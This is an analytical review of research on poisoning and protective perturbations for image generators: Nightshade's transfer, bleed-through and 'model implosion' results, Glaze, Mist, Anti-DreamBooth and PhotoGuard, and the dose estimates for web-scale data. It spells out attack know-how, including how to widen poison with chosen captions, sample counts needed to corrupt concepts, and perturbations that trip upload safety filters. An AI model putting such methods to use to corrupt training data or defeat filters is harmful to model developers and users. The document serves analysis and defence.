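An artist rarely knows which model will train on a picture, let alone which encoder that model will use. Nightshade needs an encoder to compute each perturbation, so its usefulness depends on whether the poison also works on models with different encoders.

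Shan and colleagues tested whether the poison works across models by computing it with one of their four models and training another on it. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded between 72% and 96% of the time, depending on the combination of models. An artist who guesses the wrong model could therefore end up with somewhat weaker poison, but it would still do serious damage.

Two years later, Wu and colleagues were much more pessimistic about disguised poison. They wrote that it requires knowledge of the feature space of the model under attack, and that poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". Four of the six researchers had also worked on Nightshade, so they knew the earlier results. But they give no measurement to support the claim, and the claim helps the case for their new attack, which targets captioning models instead of the generator's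 own encoder.

The two positions are compatible if transfer depends on how similar the encoders are. The models of 2022 and 2023 were closely related. Lee and colleagues note that SDXL's encoder has largely the same structure as the earlier Stable Diffusion encoder, with different training. A perturbation that misleads one could well mislead the other. Many newer generators have less similar encoders. For example, Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 8, while the one in Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks it by 16. The outside test is also consistent with this explanation, since further training of a single encoder was enough to stop most of the attack.

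DeepFloyd IF complicates this explanation. It generates pixels directly and has no compressing encoder like Stable Diffusion's, yet Nightshade corrupted it too. Part of the perturbation must therefore affect networks that process pictures quite differently. One guess is that a perturbation pushed far enough towards a cat begins to contain faint cat-like shapes, which any network might pick up.

If the perturbations generally transfer poorly to newer models, artists can do little to protect pictures that are already online. A developer can choose a new encoder years after a picture was posted, but the perturbation in the picture won't change. The artist would have to treat the picture again with an updated program and replace every copy. Someone might already have collected the old copies, and Nightshade can't affect pictures that developers scraped before the artist treated them, as Shan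 confirmed to Keegan.

### No tests on the models of 2025 and 2026

The evidence for Nightshade covers only older models. Shan's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, finished in August, includes a chapter on Nightshade, but its success-rate charts cover the same four models as the original paper. Wu and colleagues did attack FLUX, a 2024 model, but they used falsely captioned pictures rather than Nightshade. Their results show that FLUX learns from wrong captions, but not whether a perturbation computed for Stable Diffusion can fool FLUX's encoder.

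Nobody appears to have published a test of Nightshade's own perturbations on a generator released in 2025 or 2026, or an independent repeat of the full experiment with 121 concepts. Other papers sometimes restate the original findings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) says that even tens of samples can significantly bias a model, citing Shan and colleagues.

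Hobbyists usually fine-tune with DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, or with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The University of Chicago advises against testing Nightshade with code for either method, because that code is for small-scale fine-tuning, not full training. Someone who trains a LoRA on 20 Nightshade-treated pictures and sees no damage has therefore learned little about what such pictures would do to a base model.

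A proper test on a newer model need not take much computing. Lee and colleagues' updates took only about 3,100 training steps each, judging by their batch size. The most useful test would train a current open model, with its own encoder left in place, on pictures treated with the application that artists use, along with plenty of clean pictures of the same concept.

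## What the poison changes inside the model, and how it spreads

Poisoned pairs act on the link between words and parts of the picture, so their effect should show up in a word's cross-attention map.

### One poisoned word

Shan and colleagues plotted these maps for Stable Diffusion 2 before and after training it on 200 Nightshade samples. In the clean model, the map for "hat" outlined a hat and the map for "handbag" outlined a handbag. After poisoning, the maps outlined the substitute concepts, a banana and a fork.

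Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, added a control. They made three updated versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on a different set of 20,000 pairs. One set was clean, one included 200 samples linking "fish" to bicycles, and one included 200 linking "bird" to chandeliers. They then gave all three models the prompt "a photo of bird" and the same starting noise. The clean model and the "fish" model drew birds, and the map for "bird" outlined them. The "bird" model drew a chandelier, and the map for "bird" outlined the chandelier.

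The chandelier map is weaker evidence than it seems, because the word "bird" has little else to attach to in a picture that shows only a chandelier. The control is more informative, since it suggests that poisoning one word does not affect an unrelated one.

A larger test mostly supports this. Ding and colleagues trained five models, each with one poisoned word and 1% of its training pairs poisoned. They counted a picture as correct if its CLIP score with the prompt was above 0.236, which about 90% of a clean model's pictures achieve. Only 12% of the pictures for the poisoned words were correct, compared with 83% for 500 other words, which is also slightly below the clean model's rate. The pictures for the poisoned words still scored well for visual appeal, even though most showed the wrong thing.

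Poisoning also creates false associations in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has no separate cross-attention component. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) used a Nightshade-style attack as a baseline, with the slightly different aim of steering a word towards a particular feature, such as "fruit" towards strawberries or "old" towards eyeglasses. Across six such combinations, the success rate was 0 to 9% for the clean model and 52 to 94% for the poisoned ones.

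### Spread to related words

The text encoder gives related words similar numbers, so poison aimed at "dog" also affects "puppy". Shan and colleagues call this "bleed-through". They measured it in SDXL by sorting 2,000 concepts by distance from the poisoned one, on a scale where their cut-off for related words is 4.8.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 samples | Success with 300 samples |
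|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| more than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also fail up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no effect. Tripling the dose raised the success rate by only 12 percentage points on the poisoned word itself, but by 33 points on the 52 concepts at distances of 6 to 9. Users therefore can't avoid the damage by asking for a "big puppy" instead of a dog.

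The poison also spreads in ways that distance between words doesn't explain. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" with 200 samples, SDXL also failed on "a painting by Michael Whelan", a prompt that names a well-known fantasy artist but doesn't mention fantasy. The poison also affected prompts for dragons, although the text encoder places "a dragon" far from "fantasy art". It did not affect Van Gogh's style.

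A likely reason is that these prompts call for similar pictures. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) also found that poison spread to prompts nobody had targeted, and traced this to similarity between the concepts. The researchers measured similarity by generating 100 pictures for each prompt with the unpoisoned model and comparing their features. This method could detect a link between dragons and fantasy art that comparing the words would miss.

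Poisoning a style also strongly affects prompts that name its artists. Shan and colleagues poisoned 28 art styles, then prompted for 195 artists known for them without naming the style, for example "a painting by Picasso" after poisoning "cubism". With 200 samples per style, the attack succeeded on 91 to 96% of pictures, depending on the model. They list no clean baseline for these prompts, and CLIP may have misjudged some pictures, since Picasso didn't paint only cubist ones. Still, the result suggests that artists who share a style could protect their names by poisoning the style together.

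An attacker can widen the effect by choosing captions that are close in meaning to the attacked word, whether or not they contain it. With 200 samples, this raised the success rate at distances of 3 to 6 from 79% to 90%, while the rate for the word itself fell only from 96% to 94%.

Separate poisons can also combine in one picture. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 100 samples that linked "dog" to cats and another 100 that linked "fantasy art" to impressionism. Given a prompt containing both terms, the model produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

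### Many poisoned words at once

Poisoning enough words makes the whole model start to fail. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen nouns with 100 samples each, then generated 20,000 pictures from the captions of MSCOCO, a standard collection of photographs. They measured the pictures with an alignment score, which is the CLIP score between a picture and its prompt (higher is better), and with FID, which compares them with real pictures (lower is better).

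The shares of poison in this table follow from the paper's sample counts:

| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poison as share of training pairs | Alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, updated | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| | 100 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| | 250 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| | 500 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| | 250 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
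| | 500 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| | 1,000 | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Random noise | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL scored worse than AttnGAN, a 2017 generator that scored 0.26 and 35.5. With 500, its scores came close to those of random noise. Even prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "seashell", produced what looked like static.

Each row lists two possible poisoned shares for SDXL because the paper gives two sizes for the clean part of the update. The 25,000 poisoned samples for 250 concepts are a fifth of the data if the clean part has 100,000 pairs, as in the main text, or a third if it has 50,000, as in an appendix. Both shares are at least the 20% that researchers already expected to ruin a classifier, so the SDXL result doesn't show that image generators are unusually fragile.

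The model trained from scratch is better evidence. Its FID doubled when less than 5% of its data was poisoned, whereas random errors in the same share of the data still improved Chen and colleagues' models.

### A theory of why everything fails

Ding and colleagues call this general failure "model implosion" and have proposed a mathematical explanation. Cross-attention is too complicated to analyse directly, so they replace it with the simpler problem of matching two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines.

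One graph has a point for each caption, turned into numbers, and the other has a point for each picture. Lines within each graph show how similar the points are. Each training pair links a caption to a picture, and the model has to learn from these links which picture goes with any caption, including captions it has never seen.

An image generator learns better when each picture fits its caption and similar captions go with similar pictures. A poisoned pair that ties "bird" to a chandelier works against both, because a chandelier doesn't fit the word and looks nothing like the pictures tied to other captions about birds.

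Ding and colleagues measure how hard the matching is with a quantity they call Alignment Difficulty:

$$AD = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture in pair $i$, $y_i$ is its caption, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The first sum gives the average mismatch between a picture and its own caption. The second compares every pair with every other, and grows when two pictures are alike but their captions aren't, or the reverse. All the distances come from CLIP and run from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the first sum gets most of the weight.

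Poisoning one word barely changes the difficulty. If the poison makes up a share $\rho$ of the data, it rises by at most about $\alpha\rho$, which is 0.008 for 1% poison. In the five models with one poisoned word each, the difficulty was 0.444, compared with 0.441 for clean data. Ding and colleagues conjecture that the model therefore learns the false association about as easily as a true one, which fits what happened to "bird".

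For many words, they prove that if an attacker uses a fixed number of samples per word, some arrangement of the poison makes the difficulty rise as the attacker adds words. The proof assumes that every concept has equally many clean pictures, that every poisoned word has a different substitute, and that all distances are either 0 or 1, so clean pictures fit their captions perfectly and poisoned ones don't fit at all. Under these assumptions the first sum is the share of pairs that are poisoned, which necessarily grows when an attacker poisons more words. So the theorem is correct but doesn't establish much about real models.

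Ding and colleagues conjecture that, beyond some level of difficulty, the associations between captions and pictures are too tangled for any practical model to learn. The model would then produce a weighted average of the pictures tied to a caption, and an average of a bird, a chandelier and a dozen other things wouldn't look like anything in particular. The researchers can't say what that level is because it depends on the model.

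### How well the theory fits the experiments

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pairs, with 40 poisoned samples for each attacked word. Attacking 100, 250 or 500 words therefore poisoned 8%, 20% or 40% of the data. They used the same CLIP threshold of 0.236 to decide which pictures were correct.

| Poison | Words attacked | Alignment Difficulty | Correct, other words | Correct, attacked words |
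|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.441 | 90% | – |
| Mislabelled pairs | 100 | 0.470 | 66% | 64% |
| | 250 | 0.515 | 44% | 43% |
| | 500 | 0.592 | 34% | 37% |
| Disguised poison | 100 | 0.446 | 72% | 81% |
| | 250 | 0.453 | 62% | 60% |
| | 500 | 0.465 | 55% | 58% |

The model did about as badly on words that had not been attacked as on those that had. For both, the cross-attention maps showed scattered noise instead of outlining an object. With a prompt such as "a photo of dog wearing hat", the maps for "dog" and "hat" became nearly alike, which suggests the network could no longer tell the words apart. Attacking 500 less common words caused almost the same damage as attacking the 500 most common.

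Implosion doesn't seem to come from successful swaps adding up. When disguised poison targeted 100 words, the attacked words came out better than the others. Forty samples per word were apparently too few to replace "bird" with "chandelier", but the 4,000 samples across all 100 words still damaged the model. The weak effect of 40 samples is also a reason for caution about Nightshade's potency, since Shan and colleagues had reported success rates of 70 to 80% with about 50 samples per concept. The two studies used different models and tests of success, which may explain some of the gap.

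Within each kind of poison, the model got worse as the difficulty rose, as the theory predicts. But the prediction failed between the two kinds, because disguised poison on 500 words did more damage than mislabelled pairs on 100 words despite having a lower difficulty (0.465 against 0.470). This is probably because the difficulty measure relies on CLIP, while Nightshade's perturbations target the generator's own image encoder. CLIP still recognises a disguised picture of a bird as a bird, so the measure misses much of the poison.

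The experiment also added 40 poisoned samples for each additional word, so the number of words and the amount of poison rose together. For mislabelled pairs, the first sum in the formula rose almost exactly in proportion to the share of poison. It's therefore hard to tell whether attacking many words matters, or whether a large amount of poison would ruin the model however it was distributed. A better test would spread a fixed amount of poison over more and more words.

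A smaller experiment gives some support to the idea that variety matters. Ding and colleagues trained generators from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They poisoned eight classes, making 32% of the training pairs false, but the model still drew the two clean classes correctly 87% of the time. On the varied web pictures, making 20% of the pairs false reduced accuracy on unpoisoned words to 44%. With ten simple labels, a model can apparently learn the false associations and keep the true ones.

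They also updated a generator on 5,000 ImageNet pairs from 100 classes. Poisoning ten of those classes lowered accuracy on the rest only slightly, from 74% to 72%. Poisoning all 100 lowered accuracy on classes outside the update to 19%, but that meant every pair in the update was false, which no real attacker could arrange.

The newer models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost quality faster than version 1.5 when trained on the same mislabelled pairs. Many of the pictures from version 2.1 were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that the newer models' encoders or decoders, trained on higher-quality pictures, poorly handle the meaningless features an imploding model produces.

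### Why disguised poison is weaker here

Disguised poison has to cover more words than mislabelled pairs do to cause the same general damage, even though Nightshade needed far fewer samples than mislabelled pairs to corrupt a single word.

The difference probably comes from how Ding and colleagues made their mislabelled pairs. They prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" the substitute concept, which yields the same sort of typical, uniform pictures that Nightshade uses as its targets, rather than the varied photographs found on the web. Their pairs were thus roughly Nightshade without the disguise. A disguised picture only approaches the features that an actual picture of a chandelier has in full. On this reading, Nightshade's advantage over ordinary mislabelled pairs comes from uniform targets and well-chosen captions, and the disguise reduces that advantage in return for stealth.

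Wang and colleagues, working outside the Chicago laboratory, saw a similar breakdown, with pictures becoming distorted as they planted more backdoors using common methods. They then managed to plant 500 false associations with little loss of quality, but they controlled the training and gave each association a secret trigger, so everyday words could keep their meanings. Conflict between associations therefore seems to matter more than their number.

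### Going back to an earlier version

More clean training repairs an imploded model only slowly. Ding and colleagues tested this on the model in which disguised poison attacked 500 words, which left it drawing 57% of all prompts correctly. Further training on clean pairs raised that to 70% after 10,000 pairs and 73% after 30,000, compared with 90% for a clean model. They conclude that a developer would do better to return to the last version saved before the poison arrived.

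If the poison came in with an update, the developer can easily go back to the earlier, clean version of the model, but loses the money spent on the update and still has to find the bad pictures before trying again. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data has no clean version, so the developer would have to start over. Even in a casual check before release, the developer would probably notice a model that draws static for "a person", but a single corrupted word is much easier to miss.

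## Glaze and other tools against style copying

In 2022 a Reddit user trained a model to copy the style of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert, then published it for anyone to use. A copyist downloads an open model such as Stable Diffusion, fine-tunes a private copy on one artist's work, and uses it to generate new pictures in that artist's style. This kind of copying doesn't depend on what a large company trains on. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that it can take as few as 20 works and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Shawn Shan later gave a figure of five to ten pictures in IT Brew's *Glaze aims to protect artists from AI* (2023).

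If the artist treated all of those works before posting them, there is no clean data to dilute the poison. Fine-tuning also repeats each picture many times. The step count and batch size in the Glaze paper imply that its imitation models trained on each work about 4,000 times.

Glaze produces disguised poison in which the attacked concept is the artist's name and the substitute concept is another style. Shan and colleagues imitated a typical copyist by having a captioning model describe each picture and adding the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". The captioning model described the treated pictures correctly, because Glaze mostly leaves their subject matter unchanged, but this doesn't help the copyist, since the name is still tied to the wrong style.

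### How Glaze alters a picture

Glaze first chooses a target style. It uses an image encoder to turn the artist's works into features, averages those features, and measures how far the average lies from the averages for other artists and styles. It then picks at random from the styles between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. A style that is too close, such as Fauvism for an impressionist, might make no visible difference to the copies. The artist should keep the same target for every work, so that the errors add up.

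Next, Glaze uses Stable Diffusion to redraw the artwork in the target style. A charcoal portrait might become an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh, with the same face in the same position. Glaze uses this version only as a guide for altering the original.

In the last step the program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)<0.05$$

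where $x$ is the original and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the version redrawn in style $T$. The rest of the formula is the same as Nightshade's, apart from a slightly tighter limit on visible change. In 2023 it took 1.2 minutes per picture on a good graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

Glaze uses the redrawn version as its target because a small perturbation can shift the features only by a limited amount. If Glaze pulled a portrait towards an unrelated painting, much of that shift would change the face and the layout, which the artist doesn't need to hide. The original and the redrawn version differ mainly in style, so nearly all of the shift changes the style. Shan and colleagues also adapted three earlier tools that lack this step. The best of them, Fawkes, a program against face recognition, protected the style only 41% of the time.

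Glaze can work even if it shifts an artwork's features only part of the way to the target style. An image generator can draw anything between two styles, so a partial shift makes it produce a blend, such as realism with thick Van Gogh brushstrokes, instead of a copy of the artist's style.

### What artists thought of it

Shan and colleagues relied mostly on artists' judgement, because no program can reliably tell whether a picture captures someone's style. They surveyed 1,156 people from the art community, whom professional artists recruited through their own networks. Of these, 151 answered a longer follow-up.

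More than 92% of the artists surveyed were willing to post pictures altered at the 0.05 limit on their own websites. Nearly a third would have accepted a limit of 0.2, where the changes are obvious. Many already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution, so they were used to giving up some quality.

To test the protection, the researchers fine-tuned models on about two dozen works from each of 199 artists. Four were living artists who supplied private pictures, and 195 were historical. Raters saw four real works beside four imitations and judged on a five-point scale how well the protection had worked. The researchers counted the top two ratings as success.

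| Model and artists | Rated protected, without Glaze | Rated protected, with Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, living artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL-E Mega, living artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL-E Mega, historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% |

DALL-E Mega, an open imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E, copied styles poorly even without Glaze, which explains its high scores in that condition. As a check, the researchers used CLIP to pick the three most likely genres for each imitated artwork. With Glaze, the artist's real genre was missing from those three at least 96% of the time.

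People who copy a style usually generate many pictures and keep the best, so Shan and colleagues also tried 100 random starting points per prompt. Only 4.3% of cases produced even one picture in the right genre, and most artists still considered those pictures failed copies.

The gap between 5% and 94% is too large for the raters' sympathies to explain, though most of them were worried about AI and the question asked them to judge a protection. A more serious concern is that customers may be easier to fool than artists. Several participants said they could tell even the unprotected imitations from the originals on close inspection, but doubted that the public would. Some of the copies that artists rejected might therefore have been good enough to sell.

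Glaze also remained effective when the copyist's encoder differed from its own. Raters still judged the protection successful more than 90% of the time, and 92% of the time against scenario.gg, a commercial service that copied styles with an undisclosed model. However, these 2023 results are weak evidence of how well Glaze works against newer generators, whose encoders are less similar to its own.

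### Tools with other aims

AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) present in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, works without a target style. It changes a picture to make the model's training error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the usual training error without the caption, and $z_t$ is now the noisy grid for the altered picture $x+\delta$. AdvDM adjusts the pixels to raise this error, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. The model then treats the picture as unlike any real image and learns little of use from it.

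Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM mainly against textual inversion, a method that learns a new "word" for whatever a few pictures have in common and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On photographs of aeroplanes, AdvDM raised the FID of the generated pictures from 54 to 186. They also tried it on 20 paintings by each of ten artists, but judged those results only by eye.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model can adapt to pictures that were hard for it at first. In *Mist*, Liang and Wu (2023) therefore added a second aim to AdvDM's, which pulls the picture's features towards those of a fixed, high-contrast image. The image encoder normally stays frozen during fine-tuning, so the model can't adapt to this part as easily. They tested the method on Van Gogh's paintings and measured the share of generated pictures that resembled the originals. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, the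 share was 88% for untreated paintings, 38% with AdvDM's aim alone and 10% with Mist's default combination. Against textual inversion, AdvDM's aim alone did better, with 2% compared with 22% for the combination. Each figure is based on only about 50 pictures.

Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, aimed to protect people's faces. To simulate a copyist, their method fine-tunes a model on clean photographs of the person, computes perturbations that raise the model's error, trains the model on the altered photographs, and repeats. This way, the perturbations are computed against a model that is adapting to them. In a study with 40 participants, the average number of good-quality pictures out of six fell from 4.7 to 0.4, and the number showing the right person fell from 3.7 to 1.2.

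They also tried pulling every photograph towards one shared target, but this barely worked. Consistency helped Nightshade a great deal, but it is evidently not enough when the perturbation doesn't move each picture far towards the target.

PhotoGuard is meant to stop image generators from editing a photograph, for example to move two men from a tennis match to a wedding. No training takes place, so the protection depends entirely on the one picture being edited. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions. One perturbs the picture so that the encoder's features resemble those of a plain grey picture. The other, which needs far more memory, works through several steps of the editing process to try to make the final result grey. Both spoiled edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second more thoroughly. Salman and colleagues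 did not expect the protection to last unless developers trained each new model to keep responding to the old perturbations.

| Tool | Protects against | What it alters | Who must use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Fine-tuning on one artist's work | Style features, towards another style | The artist, on as many works as possible |
| AdvDM | Textual inversion and picture-to-picture copying | Pixels, to raise the training error | The artist |
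| Mist | The same, and DreamBooth | Pixels, to raise the error and pull the features towards a fixed image | The artist |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Fine-tuning on one person's face | Pixels, to raise the error of a model that is adapting | The person, on nearly every photograph |
| PhotoGuard | Editing of a single picture | Features or the final edit, towards grey | Whoever posts the picture, and in the long run the developers |

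### When only some of the pictures are protected

Most artists already have untreated work when they start using Glaze. Shan and colleagues tested a copyist who trained a model mostly on untreated works. When Glaze had altered only a quarter of the training set, raters still judged the protection successful 87.2% of the time.

Van Le and colleagues ran a similar test with four photographs per person and got a very different answer:

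| Protected photographs out of four | Generated pictures with no detectable face | Similarity to the real person, where a face appears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 7% | 0.63 |

Anti-DreamBooth had almost no effect when a quarter of the photographs were protected. Its perturbations had an average LPIPS score of 0.21, about four times Glaze's limit, so they weren't obviously weaker than Glaze's.

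Part of the explanation may be that an artist can reject an imitation because the brushwork is slightly off, whereas a face-recognition program needs only a close enough match. Glaze also pushes all of the treated works towards one style, so six of them may leave a visible trace. But 87% is surprisingly high for a set that is three-quarters clean, and it is based only on artists' judgement, so it isn't a reliable guide for an artist with a large untreated archive.

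The test also assumes that the copyist doesn't separate treated works from untreated ones. Shan and colleagues found that an automatic detector caught only about half of the treated pictures, and many of those it flagged were untreated. But a copyist can instead choose works by date. Anything posted before Glaze came out in March 2023 is untreated unless the artist has replaced it, and 20 old works are enough. Shan and colleagues concede that copyists can imitate established artists from older work alone.

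Newer artists are better placed to protect their style. Over 40% of artists with work online expected to add at least a quarter as many pictures again within a year. If they treated all the new ones, treated work would make up about a fifth of their total. More than 81% said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about someone copying their old style.

### Glaze since 2023

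Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI 'style cloaking' tool Glaze 2.0* (2024) dates version 1.0 to 28 June 2023 and version 2.0, which was faster and more robust, to 15 April 2024. In June 2024 the Glaze Project changed the method again in version 2.1 to resist a new attack that had removed much of Glaze's protection. As of November 2026 the project offers version 2.2, whose only announced new feature is support for Nvidia's newer graphics cards on Windows.

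The survey results all predate version 1.0, so they don't cover the current program or its resistance to current attacks. Artists without a suitable computer can use WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only web service for artists who don't use generative AI. The Glaze Project keeps the program's code closed to make attacks harder. It also warns that the program's changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

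### Copying a style without fine-tuning

If a base model has already learned a style, a copyist can reproduce the style by typing its name, without fine-tuning. In 2022 this worked for the styles of well-known artists such as the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski. The Glaze Project says its tool is "less or not effective" for styles that models such as SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3 have already learned, and gives impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime as examples.

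Glaze still had a 93.3% success rate for historical artists, many of whose works were in Stable Diffusion's training data, because the copyist in that test always fine-tuned on treated pictures. This damaged a model that could already imitate some of the artists. A real copyist who wanted a Van Gogh would use the original model instead. The result shows that Glaze can override what a model has learned, but this is of little practical use to anyone whose style is already in the base model.

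The bigger change is that users of OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok can copy from a single reference picture by uploading it and describing what they want done with it. This involves no training, so a perturbation can't build up a false association over thousands of repetitions and has to mislead a model whose details are undisclosed at the first attempt.

In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that PhotoGuard and similar protections were ineffective against these three commercial editors, although such methods still work on open models. They did not test Glaze, and they studied editing rather than style copying. But Glaze also computes its perturbations on an open model's encoder, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better. The Glaze paper's evidence on single pictures is one example from 2023, in which PEZ, a method that infers a prompt from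 a picture, failed to copy a treated painting by the artist Karla Ortiz.

Nasery and colleagues got better results by instead attacking the safety filter that checks uploads. Their perturbations make an ordinary picture look to the filter like forbidden content, such as gore, so the editor refuses to work on it. This succeeded more than 88% of the time on all three services. An artist might hesitate to use the method on a portfolio, since the filters of a gallery site or social network could misclassify the pictures too.

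Glaze still addresses a real threat, because hobbyists can keep fine-tuning open models. But it covers less of the problem than it did in 2023, when copying a lesser-known artist well usually meant training a model on that artist's work.

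## How far clean data dilutes the poison

Developers train large image generators on hundreds of millions, and sometimes billions, of captioned pictures. The poisoning experiments used about a million at most, and many used 100,000 or fewer. Because of this gap, sceptics think a few hundred poisoned pictures of handbags may ruin a small model but would have little effect on a large one, whose training set contains many more good pictures of handbags.

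Generators also learn well despite the false captions already common on the web. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared what pictures show with what their captions mention, and found mismatches in 5 to 36% of pairs. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) searched LAION for captions that name a particular person or art style, and found that on average only 60% of the pictures showed the person or style named. Stable Diffusion still learned to draw many of these people and styles.

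Those errors are mostly scattered, though, while poisoned captions are all wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that models can benefit when up to 7.5% of captions are wrong at random, but this doesn't show how much clean data it takes to offset several hundred poisoned ones. The most direct measurement comes from Nightshade's own makers and partly supports the sceptics.

### The 2% rule

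Using the generator they had trained from scratch on a million pairs, Shan and colleagues added increasing numbers of clean pictures related to an attacked concept and counted how many Nightshade pictures were needed to push the attack success rate above 90%. The number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged about 2% of it.

Doubling the number of clean handbag pictures doubles the amount of poison needed, so no fixed number of poisoned samples is enough at every scale. But this rule applies only to pictures related to the attacked concept, so another hundred million pictures of bridges and soup would not protect "handbag".

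The earlier toy calculation predicts this straight line. Once there are many pairs, $n$ of them push the weights by roughly $\ell n\sqrt{c}$, which is proportional to their number. The poison then matches the clean data when the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs reaches $\sqrt{c_{\text{clean}}/c_{\text{poison}}}$. With the invented values of 0.05 and 0.8, that is 25%. To lower it to 2%, each poisoned picture would also have to push about 12 times as hard as a clean one, perhaps because it causes a larger training error.

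There are two reasons to suspect that 2% is too low, and the first is in the paper's other results. The model had an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept before Shan and colleagues added any, and 2% of that is 45. Yet they report a success rate of only 70 to 80% with 50 poisoned pictures. If reaching 90% took between 50 and 200, the true share would be between 2 and 9%.

A model that fitted its training set perfectly would reproduce the mixture it saw, so with 2% poison it would produce a cat in one picture out of 50. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, which means the model was far from a perfect fit. A larger network, or one trained for longer, might reproduce the mixture more closely, and an attacker might then need much more poison.

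### From a million pairs to the web

About 600,000 of LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million captions mention a dog, so by the 2% rule it would take about 12,000 Nightshade samples to corrupt "dog" in a model trained from scratch on the whole collection.

An attack using plain mislabelled pairs would need far more of them. In the million-pair model, it took 500 to 1,000 such pairs to overcome 2,260 clean pictures. If the number needed scales in the same way, which nobody has measured, poisoning "dog" would take some 130,000 to 265,000 pairs.

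The same arithmetic for other words gives very different answers:

| Concept | Related clean pictures | Nightshade samples needed | Mislabelled pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 1,400 | 16,000–32,000 |
| anime | 216,000 | 4,300 | 48,000–96,000 |
| dog | 600,000 | 12,000 | 130,000–265,000 |
| sculpture | 5.9 million | 118,000 | 1.3–2.6 million |
| portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 | 4.4–8.7 million |

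These figures are extrapolations. "Dog" has about 265 times as many clean pictures in LAION-Aesthetic as the average concept had in the original million pairs, and the linear trend may not hold over that range. The count for "dog" also leaves out captions that say only "puppy" or "hound", which the other rows include, so 12,000 is probably too low. But some of the supposedly clean pictures don't show what their captions mention, which would make the attack a little easier.

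Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that 100 samples are enough for any word. A well-organised group of artists could produce 1,400 pictures for "alien", and perhaps 12,000 for "dog", but would be very unlikely to produce 394,000 for "portrait". For a model trained on all of LAION-5B, every number in the table would be roughly ten times higher.

Poisoning works best on a concept whose pictures mostly belong to one owner. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison its pictures of Cinderella. Each picture such an owner poisons adds a poisoned picture to the training data and removes a clean one.

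### Why 100 samples were enough for Stable Diffusion XL

The 2% rule seems to conflict with another of the paper's results. Before the attack, the existing generators had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures. Two per cent of that is nearly 20,000, yet 100 Nightshade samples had an 85% success rate on SDXL.

As with the mislabelled pairs, the reason is that the update did not include the earlier pictures. The new batch had perhaps 100 clean pictures of dogs, so the model trained on about one poisoned picture for every clean one.

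Wu and colleagues used an even larger dose in fine-tuning, with 3,125 poison pairs out of 12,500. They assigned each picture to a single concept and chose their targets from the 100 most common concepts, so the 9,375 clean pairs averaged at most about 94 for each of those 100. The poison therefore probably outnumbered the clean pictures of the same concept.

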